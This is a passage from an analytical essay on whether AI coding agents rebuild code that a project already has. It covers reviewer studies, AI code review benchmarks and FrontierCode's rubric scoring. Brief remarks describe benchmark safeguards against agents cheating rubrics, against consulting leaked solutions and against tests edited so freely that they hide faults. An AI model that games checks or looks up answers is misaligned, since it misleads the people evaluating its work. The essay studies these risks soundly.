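Such a reward does nothing to correct a model's habit of writing loops, but it doesn't obviously create the habit either. It could if library calls failed more often than hand-written code during training, for instance because a package was missing from the machine. Hand-written code would then earn the reward more reliably. This is a conjecture, since none of the studies discussed here varied the reward. Lang and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-5 gives up style to get more programs right is a conjecture for the same reason.

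Newer models generally copy less of their own code in SlopCodeBench, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the best recall in the Rails benchmark. If training on tests steadily made the problem worse, we would expect newer models to do worse. But the companies may have started to reward quality as well, so the trend doesn't settle the question. Experiments that add a quality reward to one model's training are a better way to find out.

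*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub. Agents imported at least one new library in 29.5% of them, but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. At least 94% of the 5,823 pull requests that imported a library outside the standard library added no dependency, so the agents evidently used packages that the projects already had. They also imported 3,988 different packages, far more than the few dozen that each model used in the BigCodeBench experiment.

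Twist and Zhang suggest that agents add few dependencies because they struggle to install packages. They cite other research on those difficulties but didn't look for failed installations in their own data. Many changes need no new package, and some projects discourage adding one. The study also has no matching sample of pull requests by people, so it can't show that adding dependencies in 1.3% of pull requests is unusually low for the work involved.

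### The likeliest causes differ by type of code

When a model rewrites a common standard-library function, the most likely cause seems to be that it fails to recall the function or habitually writes familiar code instead. `Counter`, for example, appears in a great many of the programs models are trained on and needs no installation. The evidence is indirect, though, because the best tests of whether models use what they know concern languages and whole libraries, not individual functions. Ignorance is more plausible for functions that are rare or that changed after a model's training. The effort of installing a package matters only if the project doesn't already have it, and its effect is still mostly a guess.

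The Rails results suggest that models reimplement framework features partly because they don't reliably recall them, since models sometimes used a feature only after a command had printed its name. Missing packages can't be the cause, because Rails was already installed. But the benchmark didn't test whether models could explain the features they missed, so the results don't show whether the models failed to recall those features or never knew them.

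Why agents duplicate a project's own code depends on who wrote it. With an existing library, they often fail to open the relevant files, so better searching should help. Agents also duplicate functions they wrote themselves, but searching isn't the problem there. The poor quality of their earlier code probably explains some of this duplication, but not all of it, because Qwen3.7-plus called many more of those functions when it was given a list of them and a reminder to use them.

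## Do human reviewers catch it?

Reviewers catch some of it, but nobody has measured what share. Measuring that would require a set of pull requests known to reimplement existing code and a count of those that reviewers objected to. The closest studies cover how often maintainers reject code that passes its tests and what reviewers write about agents' pull requests.

### Rejections after the tests pass

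In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how maintainers judge AI-written code. It hired two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. Five models wrote the patches, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

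METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It mixed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in with the AI ones. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, except that the projects' automatic checks were unavailable and METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had once been good enough to merge. METR treated this gap as noise, since reviewers disagree with each other and standards change over the years. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the tasks scores 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores needed no correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

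After the correction, the models' merge scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

The size of the gap depends on only 47 human patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. METR's uncorrected gap of 34.9 points implies that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%. Maintainers would still be stricter than the tests at either end of that margin, but the corrected gap would be 16 points if the true rate for human patches were 55%, and 30 points if it were 81%.

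The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. "Code quality" covered verbose code and broken project conventions as well as missed reuse, and METR didn't count these separately. A rejection for quality may therefore have meant a rebuilt helper function or just needless comments. (FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, grades code against maintainers' rubrics, which can list such faults individually.) Quality varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests but more that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was clearly worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

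The tasks were also small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room to rebuild anything large. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The agents had only one attempt, while a person would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, so METR says its results don't show a limit on what agents can do.

METR paid the maintainers by the hour and added a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, which gave them good reason to look closely. A tired, unpaid reviewer may be less strict.

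### The other function isn't in the diff

Reviewers mostly read a diff, a view of the lines that a pull request adds and removes. Here is a diff that adds a function to a file for exporting orders:

```diff
--- a/orders/export.py
+++ b/orders/export.py
@@ -1,2 +1,6 @@
 import csv
 
+def tidy_phone(text):
+    digits = [ch for ch in text if ch.isdigit()]
+    return "".join(digits)[-10:]
+
```

The plus signs mark new lines. The function keeps the digits of a phone number and returns the last ten. It works, and its tests pass. But the project already has this function in another file, `contacts/format.py`:

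```python
def normalise_phone(raw):
    return re.sub(r"\D", "", raw)[-10:]
```

The `re.sub` call deletes everything except digits, so both functions return the same result for an ordinary phone number. The diff doesn't show `normalise_phone` because the pull request doesn't change the file that defines it. To object, a reviewer has to remember the older function or search for it. They would find it by searching for "phone", but not for `tidy_phone`.

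A reviewer could see a mistake inside `tidy_phone` in the code itself. A hand-written loop that reimplements `Counter` is just as visible, and the reviewer needs to know only Python to suggest the replacement. Spotting a missed Rails feature takes knowledge of Rails, while a missed helper function is noticeable only to someone who knows the project. Knowledge of the project is the scarcest of these, especially in a large project where nobody has read all the code.

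*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many review comments depend on knowledge beyond the changed file. Experienced engineers checked 1,505 comments on 200 pull requests and recorded how much context each one required. The diff was enough for 754 comments, and another 518 needed the rest of the changed file. The other 233, or 15%, required wider context, such as other files. The true share could be higher, because language models drafted 1,114 of the comments before the engineers checked them, and the models may have missed more of the issues that involve other files.

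### A redundancy score and the tone of comments

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers tend to overlook duplicated code. They support this with one measurement of the code and one of the reviewers' comments.

For the code, they calculated how closely the new functions in a pull request resemble the functions already in the project:

```text
score = max over new functions f, existing functions g of  cos(v(f), v(g))
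```

Here `v(f)` is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model called CodeSage-Large produces for the function `f`. Functions that do similar things should get similar lists, even if their wording differs, so the score can pick up Type-4 clones. `cos` is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The score is the highest value for any pair. Suppose the phone pull request also adds a function `write_rows`, and the comparisons come out like this:

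| New function | Similarity to `normalise_phone` | Similarity to `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy_phone` | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| `write_rows` | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The pull request scores 0.82 no matter how original `write_rows` is. The researchers chose the maximum because a single bad duplicate can cause trouble later. Before scoring, they used a tool to exclude functions that the pull request's author had only moved or renamed.

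In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents, the score averaged 0.2867 for those by agents and 0.1532 for those by people.

These numbers are not shares of duplicated code. A high score doesn't prove duplication, because two functions that save different kinds of records can look very similar and both be necessary. Huang and colleagues don't report checking whether the highest-scoring pairs were real duplicates. The score also compares new code only with the project's own functions, so reimplementing `Counter` would not raise it.

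A bigger problem is that the maximum depends on how many functions a pull request adds, since each new function is another chance to resemble existing code. The averages are also oddly low for maximums over so many comparisons, which suggests that many pull requests scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. A difference in the share of zeros could produce the gap by itself. If every pull request with a new function scored 0.6, and 48% of agents' pull requests but only 26% of people's added one, the averages would be almost exactly as reported, with no difference in duplication. Huang and colleagues don't compare pull requests with equal numbers of new functions.

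The comment analysis used a larger set of 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. It excluded comments by bots, and a language model classified the rest as neutral or as showing anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's pull requests more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise.

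From this, Huang and colleagues infer that AI-written code looks so plausible that reviewers check whether it works and forget to check whether it repeats existing code. That may be true, but the tone of a comment doesn't show what the reviewer noticed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) quotes a reviewer's entire comment on an agent's pull request: "Use rootedParentOf util function." The comment is unemotional, but it catches this fault. An angry comment may be about something else, such as a missing test. Reviewers may also be less likely to get angry at a bot.

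The two measurements don't cover the same pull requests either, since the redundancy scores come from crewAI alone and the emotion data comes from all the projects together. Huang and colleagues could test their idea much more directly by taking the crewAI pull requests with the highest scores, confirming which ones duplicate existing code, and checking whether anyone objected.

### What reviewers write about agents' code

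Farrag's own study comes closer to counting such objections. A program extracted the names of files, functions and classes from 92,042 comments by human reviewers on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects. It then looked up each name in the project as it stood before the change. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something that already existed in a part of the project the pull request hadn't changed. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, about 1% of the comments matched by coincidence.

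In a checked sample of comments on agents' pull requests, 82% of those the program flagged were correct, but it found only 59% of those it should have flagged. Correcting for both errors raises the 6.5% to about 9%. In roughly two thirds of the confirmed cases, which corresponds to about 6% of all comments, the reviewer was telling the contributor to read, reuse, imitate or update existing code. An unknown share of those were requests for reuse. The program also misses comments that don't name the existing code, such as "don't we have something for this already?"

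Reviewers sometimes notice missed reuse. But the share of review comments about it doesn't measure how often they catch it, because nobody knows how many rebuilt functions passed through the same pull requests without comment.

Project members did not mention existing code more often than outsiders on agents' pull requests. Farrag had also expected this difference, since members should know the code better. The result is weak evidence against the idea that catching duplicates takes inside knowledge, because GitHub's membership labels are a crude guide to who knows which code. Reviewers mentioned existing code more often in larger projects, which have more of it, and the increase was about as steep on people's pull requests as on agents'.

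Broader surveys of review comments have no separate category for missed reuse. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a small language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes. The theme covering features and correct behaviour accounted for 38.5% of comments, and the one covering restructuring, simplifying and removing redundancy accounted for 14%. A request to call an existing helper could fall under either, because the first theme's keywords include "helper" and "utility" and the second's include "redundant". The 14% also includes comments about unused code, which is a different fault.

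*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that 18.2% of sampled comments by projects' most active developers proposed a different solution. In one, the reviewer asked the agent to call `GetIncludedPlatforms` instead of `GetAllPlatforms` throughout a file. The agent had used an existing function, but not the most suitable one.

Some reviewers fix the problem themselves. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compares 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 by people. The projects merged 475 of the Claude Code pull requests, and contributors revised 214 of those first. In 58 of the 214 (27%), the revisions included restructuring, often to remove duplicated code. One developer found the same start-up steps in several parts of a program and moved them into a shared module. The researchers didn't classify the revisions to people's pull requests, so the 27% can't be compared with a rate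 for human code. Claude also helped with many of the revisions, so a person didn't necessarily write the cleaner version.

Two of the rejections in that study are clear cases of missed reuse. Maintainers turned down one pull request because the project's existing themes could do the same job more simply. They closed another because it bypassed the project's own mechanism for serialization, which converts data into a form that a program can store or send. But 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests have no explanation, and maintainers may have rejected some of those for the same reason.

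Most accepted pull requests also have no review comments. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, only 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests had any, and developers left about three quarters of the 6,819 unmodified. When a pull request has no comments, the record doesn't show whether the maintainer read it carefully and found nothing wrong or merged it unread.

### Do AI reviewers do any better?

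Much of the visible review of agents' code now comes from other AI systems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines agents' pull requests in popular projects. Among those with a recorded review, 7,625 (59%) had comments only from agents, 1,316 only from people, and 4,034 from both. It therefore matters a good deal whether AI reviewers can spot code that reimplements an existing function.

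No benchmark here directly tests whether reviewers catch code that duplicates existing functions. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers pull requests with known defects, built from SWE-bench. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. But those defects are bugs, and searching a project for similar functions is a different task, so an AI reviewer that misses two thirds of the bugs could still be good at finding duplicates.

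AACR-Bench is more useful here because it separates issues by how much context they require. Zhang and colleagues tested five models in several ways. In the simplest, the model saw the changed code and the pull request's title and description, but no retrieved code. In another, it ran as an agent in Claude Code and could explore the project. These are the shares of the known issues that each model found:

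| Model | No retrieved code: diff issues | No retrieved code: wider issues | As an agent: diff issues | As an agent: wider issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 43% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 37% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34% | 18% | 4% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 21% | 7% | 4% |

A reviewer could find "diff issues" from the diff alone, but finding "wider issues" requires context from elsewhere in the project. Without retrieved code, every model did worse on the wider issues than on the diff issues. As agents, three of the five did noticeably better on the wider issues, which fits the idea that exploring the project helps. But the agents missed most issues of both kinds because they wrote far fewer comments. In some cases, a larger share of their comments was valid. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 40% as an agent and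 9% without retrieved code.

Oddly, GPT-5.2 found 43% of the wider issues without seeing the wider code. It may have guessed well, or the title and description may have given it enough information. Some of the tested models also helped draft the list of known issues, which probably inflates their scores. The wider issues include every fault that involves other files, so the table doesn't show how often the models caught code that ignored an existing helper function.

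Review comments suggest that AI reviewers seldom direct people to existing code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. More than 95% of the conversations that AI reviewers started were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked questions and shared knowledge, which included pointing to files already in the project. Sharing knowledge made up only 4% to 6% of their comments, but contributors adopted 76% of the concrete code suggestions that came with it, a higher rate than for any other type of comment. AI reviewers made too few such suggestions for the researchers to report a rate.

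Overall, contributors adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports a similar gap for earlier tools, where people's comments led to changes 60% of the time and AI comments did so between 0.9% and 19.2% of the time. The AI suggestions that contributors adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's suggestions did. Replacing a rebuilt function with a call to the original would normally shrink the code, so AI reviewers probably didn't propose this often.

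AI review comments can be useful even when few are adopted. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT raised many quality issues that the people had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful, though someone has to spend time reading and dismissing the rest.

Even a correct report of duplication may not lead to a change. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 470 discussions in which developers replied to an AI reviewer's comment but left it unresolved. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developers had designed the code that way on purpose. Duplication can also be deliberate, as in the Transformers library.

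AI review doesn't seem to have reduced reviewers' workload much either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 82% of 2,590 survey respondents had used AI to review code, but it found no support for the idea that this removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code. A reviewer short of time is unlikely to search the project for an existing equivalent of every new function.

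Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewer commented on an agent's code, and in 872 of them the agent was reviewing its own work. An agent that missed an existing function while writing the code may well miss it again in review, unless it is instructed to search.

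## How can a benchmark score engineering quality as well as correctness?

Benchmark builders, unlike reviewers, can find out in advance which existing function a change should call and make calling it part of the score. They still need a way to check each patch, and the available methods can give conflicting results even for two lines of code.

Here is an invented case. An online shop wants its receipts to show the total in the customer's currency. The project already has a function, `format_price`, which turns an amount and a currency code into text such as "€1,250.00". One patch calls it, and another does the formatting itself:

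```python
# Patch A
line = "Total: " + format_price(order.total, order.currency)

# Patch B
symbol = {"EUR": "€", "USD": "$", "GBP": "£"}[order.currency]
line = f"Total: {symbol}{order.total:,.2f}"
```

In Patch B, the dictionary supplies the symbol, and `:,.2f` writes the number with commas and two decimal places. The shop sells in only these three currencies, so both patches print the same receipts and pass the same tests. If the shop later accepts Swiss francs, a programmer who updates `format_price` will also have to remember to update the dictionary in Patch B.

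### Four ways to check a patch

Most linters would find nothing wrong with Patch B. It is short, and its cyclomatic complexity is 1, the minimum, because it has no branches. Linters and complexity counts take little compute and give the same answer every time. They are good at finding overlong functions, needless `else` branches and any hand-written pattern that somebody has written a rule for, but no general linter has a rule for one shop's `format_price`. Complexity counts can also penalise code that is easy to read. A function that picks the right reader for each of twelve file types with a chain of `if` and `elif` has a complexity of 13, above the limit of 10 in SlopCodeBench's erosion measure. An agent could get under the limit by splitting the chain into two functions, without improving the code.

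A check for calls to a named function catches Patch B at once. API recall in the Rails benchmark and the reuse rate in RepoReuse both rest on this idea. A basic version for Python takes a few lines:

```python
import ast

def calls(source, name):
    return any(
        isinstance(node, ast.Call)
        and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name)
        and node.func.id == name
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
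    )
```

`ast.parse` turns the code into a tree of its parts, and `ast.walk` visits each one. `calls` returns `True` if any part is a call to a function with the given name. Unlike a plain text search, it ignores a comment that only mentions `format_price`. It would wrongly fail a patch that calls `money.format_price(...)`, because Python stores a name after a dot differently, but a few more lines of code would fix that.

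Indirect calls are harder to allow for in a check like RepoReuse's. If the project also has a function `receipt_total` that calls `format_price`, a patch that uses `receipt_total` fails the check. The check also passes a patch that calls `format_price` and ignores the result.

The redundancy score for crewAI's pull requests measures the similarity between functions. This approach needs no list of expected calls and can catch a reimplementation that is worded differently. Patch B could still go undetected, because its two lines sit inside a longer function that prints the whole receipt, and that function has little in common with `format_price`. The score can also flag functions that should stay separate. If the shop calculates German and Austrian sales tax with two nearly identical functions, merging them would cause trouble as soon as one country changed its rules. Someone also has to choose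 how similar two functions must be before they are flagged.

The most flexible method is to have a language model grade the patch against a rubric. One criterion might be that receipts format prices with the project's existing code. The model can then accept `format_price`, `money.format_price` or `receipt_total`, and reject Patch B. It doesn't have to find the helper function, which is the hard part for a human reviewer, because whoever wrote the rubric already knows about it. But the rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so a patch that ignores some other helper may get full marks. The model can also misread the code or give the same patch different marks on different runs. And if the tax office required a format that `format_price` couldn't produce, Patch B might be the right choice, but it would still lose marks under a rubric that required the helper.

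### How FrontierCode works

The FrontierCode benchmark combines several of these instruments to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, introduced it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

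The agent gets a short request, on average about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark built from real projects. It also gets the project's guidelines on tests, linting and style. It has to work out the rest of what the maintainer wants from the code, as a human contributor would. These are the main checks on its patch:

| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
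|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the patch |
| Does it build cleanly and leave other features working? | Commands, such as the project's own build and style checks |
| Are the agent's own tests any good? | They must fail on the code as it was before the patch |
| Does it change only what it should? | Limits on the files and the number of lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
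| Is the code well written? | A language model grades the diff against a written criterion |

The check runs the agent's tests on the old code, where a test for a bug fix should fail. If it passes while the bug is still there, it can't detect the bug.

Adapting the hidden tests can keep them from failing a patch over a harmless difference, such as printing "Currency not supported" where a test expects "Unknown currency". With a tool called mutagent, a language model edits the test or the program so that the two match before the test runs. This makes the tests fairer to unusual solutions, but a model that edits too freely could hide a real fault.

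Missed reuse would mostly come under the last row of the table, the language model's grade for code quality. How much it costs depends on how the maintainer classifies the criterion. A blocker is something that would make the maintainer refuse the patch, such as a wrong result, poor performance or a change to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover matters like readability and style, which needn't stop a merge. A patch passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is a weighted total that drops to zero if it misses one:

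```text
if the patch misses any blocker:  score = 0
otherwise:                        score = weight of criteria met / weight of all criteria
```

Lu and colleagues call the score a "weighted aggregate", and the division here is the simplest way to calculate one. The receipts rubric below is invented, as are the patches. Patch C is Patch A plus a cleanup of four unrelated files.

| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
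|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts show the right totals | Blocker | 30 | Met | Met | Met |
| The existing tests still pass | Blocker | 20 | Met | Met | Met |
| Only the receipt code and its tests change | Blocker | 10 | Met | Met | Missed |
| The new test fails on the old code | Non-blocker | 10 | Met | Met | Met |
| Prices go through the project's existing code | Non-blocker | 20 | Met | Missed | Met |
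| Names and layout follow the project's style | Non-blocker | 10 | Met | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | | **100%** | **80%** | **0%** |

Patches A and B pass the same tests, but B loses 20 points for ignoring `format_price`. Patch C calls `format_price` but scores 0. If the maintainer had made the use of existing code a blocker, Patch B would also score 0, the same as a patch that printed the wrong totals. Whether a criterion is a blocker can therefore affect the score much more than its weight does.

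Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort, averages the five results, and reports the level with the best average. This inflates every model's score a little, because the best of several averages is partly due to luck, and it helps models with many effort levels the most.

### A warning split between two streams

Lu and colleagues describe one task from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to write a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the project. The function must put `warning:` in front of the message and send it to standard error, the output channel for problems, even if the user hasn't asked for detailed messages.

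Some warnings run over several lines. With shorter messages than the real ones, there are two ways to print them:

```cpp
// What the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes schema identifiers.\n"
              << "Only do this for old tools.\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes schema identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Only do this for old tools.\n";
```

In C++, `<<` sends text to an output stream, and `std::cerr` is the stream for standard error. The maintainer's version sends both lines to whatever stream `LOG_WARNING()` returns. Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function only for the opening line and wrote the later lines directly to `std::cerr`. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` again for each line would have been wrong too, because each call adds another `warning:`.

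Both versions print the same text, so a test that checks the output can't distinguish them. Their behavior would differ if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file. The opening line of each warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

The benchmark treats departing from the maintainer's form as a blocker, so a patch written Opus's way scores 0, which seems harsh. The request was about messages that begin with `warning:`, and a literal reader could argue that the later lines don't. In an ordinary review, the maintainer could ask for the correction in one comment and merge the patch soon after. But the task was meant to put all the warnings under one function, and Opus's version doesn't, so it deserved to lose some marks.

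Opus bypassed a function it had just written, which is slightly different from rebuilding an old helper. This is closer to the fault in RepoReuse, where agents failed to call functions they had written in earlier turns.

### Scores from June to November 2026

When FrontierCode came out, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition calls these sets Extended, Main and Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Claude Fable 5 raised the top score to 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That must be a Diamond score, since it was well ahead of Opus 4.8, which already had 34.3% on Main.

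Version 1.1 tightened the rules on internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may look things up, but a run scores 0 if the agent consults a source that contains the solution. The rule matters because the projects and many of the original fixes are public.

Cognition released version 2.0 of FrontierCode on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it covers 55% more projects and includes security fixes and performance work. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Cognition also lists reusing existing abstractions among the things users want but don't ask for.

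Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The 1.1 scores in this table are for the 100 Main tasks. The 1.1 score for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition's announcement of its own coding model.

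| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 41.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
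| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and promotes their "cleaner code style" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of the new Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) repeats the comparison without giving a score for either model. The 42.8% in the table is for the older GPT-6 Astra.

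More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports from Anthropic's own figures that Fable 5.2 scored lower at maximum effort than at the level below, and cost an average of $44.70 per task. At high effort, it cost $6.72 and scored nearly the same as Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, which cost $12.82.

The eight models that Cognition compared on both versions scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and are 28 points apart on version 2.0, so the new version separates them better. All eight score lower on version 2.0, probably in part because a patch must meet every blocker to pass and the new version has 43% more blockers. If a patch has a 90% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, it passes 48% of the time with seven blockers and 35% of the time with ten.

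### A low score is not a rate of hand-rolled code

The 54.5 points that Opus 5.5 lost include wrong results, bugs fixed in one place and left in another, weak tests, changes to unrelated files, faults of style and missed reuse. The overall score of 45.5% doesn't separate these, so it doesn't mean that the model wrote poor code more than half the time. A model that wrote only patches like the invented Patch C would score 0 even though it called the existing function every time.

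The score sets a lower limit on the pass rate. No run can score more than 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have met all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its runs. It might have passed 46% of them with nearly perfect marks, or 60% with an average mark of 76%. Cognition also calculates a pass rate, which helps to distinguish these cases but doesn't show whether a failed blocker was a functional fault, a scope violation or a matter of design.

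For the same reason, Fable 5.2's gain of nearly 17 points over Fable 5.1 doesn't show that it reuses more code. It may fix bugs more thoroughly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is near the bottom of the table, yet it called more of the existing functions than any other model tested on RepoReuse. RepoReuse compared it with models that aren't in this table, so the two rankings don't contradict each other, but a model can evidently be fairly good at reuse and still score badly on FrontierCode.

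Cognition could publish something closer to a reuse rate. It has already grouped its criteria about thoroughness, and it could also label those that require existing code, then report how often each model meets them in runs that pass the functional tests. As in the Rails benchmark, the rate would still cover only tasks whose writers had thought of a function to reuse.

### How far to trust the scores

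In June, Cognition had no plans to publish the FrontierCode tasks, because models might then be trained on them. Companies that make models can use the evaluation, but other researchers can't read most of the rubrics to judge whether a blocker is reasonable. Epoch AI copies its list of version 1.1 scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so the list isn't an independent test. The Rails benchmark's tasks and runs, by contrast, are public.

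Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin to companies ranging from startups to the Fortune 500, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). In September, it advertised SWE-2 with a score on its own benchmark. SWE-2 came within one point of Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 of that benchmark while costing 64% less. On version 2.0, Fable 5.1 is 8.5 points ahead, and SWE-2 has dropped from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared.

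Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 hardly changed, from 5.8 points on the older tasks to 6.2 on the new ones. The extra training therefore helped about as much on both sets, which counts against the explanation that SWE-2 suited the older tasks unusually well. Cognition also published the less flattering result. The choice of tasks or blockers could still be biased in a subtler way, but any such bias hasn't put Cognition's model at the top.

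It is harder to judge whether the rubrics are fair. Each one reflects what a maintainer wants in a particular project. This is partly intentional, since one project may require a helper that another treats as optional. But maintainers disagree. METR found that maintainers rejected patches their own projects had once merged, so a different maintainer might well have made the `LOG_WARNING()` criterion a non-blocker.

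Cognition uses several checks to catch rubrics that are too narrow or too lenient. Each task's author has to write a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid. The author also acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer, trying to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, and Devin looks for other ways to cheat. The author then writes four more solutions of varying quality, whose scores should be spread between 0 and 100%. An experienced team leader and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random selection to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

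These controls should catch a rubric that accepts only the reference solution. They are less likely to catch one that reflects personal taste, because the same person writes both the rubric and the alternative solution. A better test would be to have a second maintainer of the same project grade the same patches separately, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often maintainers agree.

For version 2.0, Cognition also examined the reference solutions more closely. In 80% of the tasks, the reference now differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. The audits found real faults, at least in how the code behaves. They often turned up unusual cases the original developers had missed, and in one project an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainer.

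There is less evidence about the language model that grades code quality. Cognition prefers ordinary tests wherever they can settle a question, and leaves idiom, readability and design to the model. The model has a rubric that names what to look for, so its task is easier than that of the AI reviewers in AACR-Bench, which had to find the faults themselves. The reviewers' low scores therefore don't show that a grader with a good rubric would do badly.

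Lu and colleagues describe FrontierCode's accuracy in two ways. In one place they say its false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, and in another they say it makes 81% fewer errors of every kind than other leading benchmarks. They define a false positive as a wrong solution that passes and a false negative as a correct one that fails. A grader could make few of these errors and still often misjudge whether a correct patch should have called an existing function.

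Ordinary tests also produce grading errors. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 potentially broken tasks in a benchmark graded by tests. Under FrontierCode's scoring rule, however, some errors change the score much more than others. If the model wrongly marks Patch A as ignoring the existing code, the patch loses 20 points under the invented rubric, but it would lose all 100 if that criterion were a blocker.

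## Does it make software harder to maintain?

The number of points deducted for a duplicate function should depend on the trouble it causes later. The best-documented problem is that a programmer fixes a bug in one version but leaves it in the other, not knowing the other exists. Researchers have counted such cases in human-written programs, but for AI-written code they have mostly measured rough substitutes, such as how soon someone changes a line or reverts a pull request.

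### One fix, two functions

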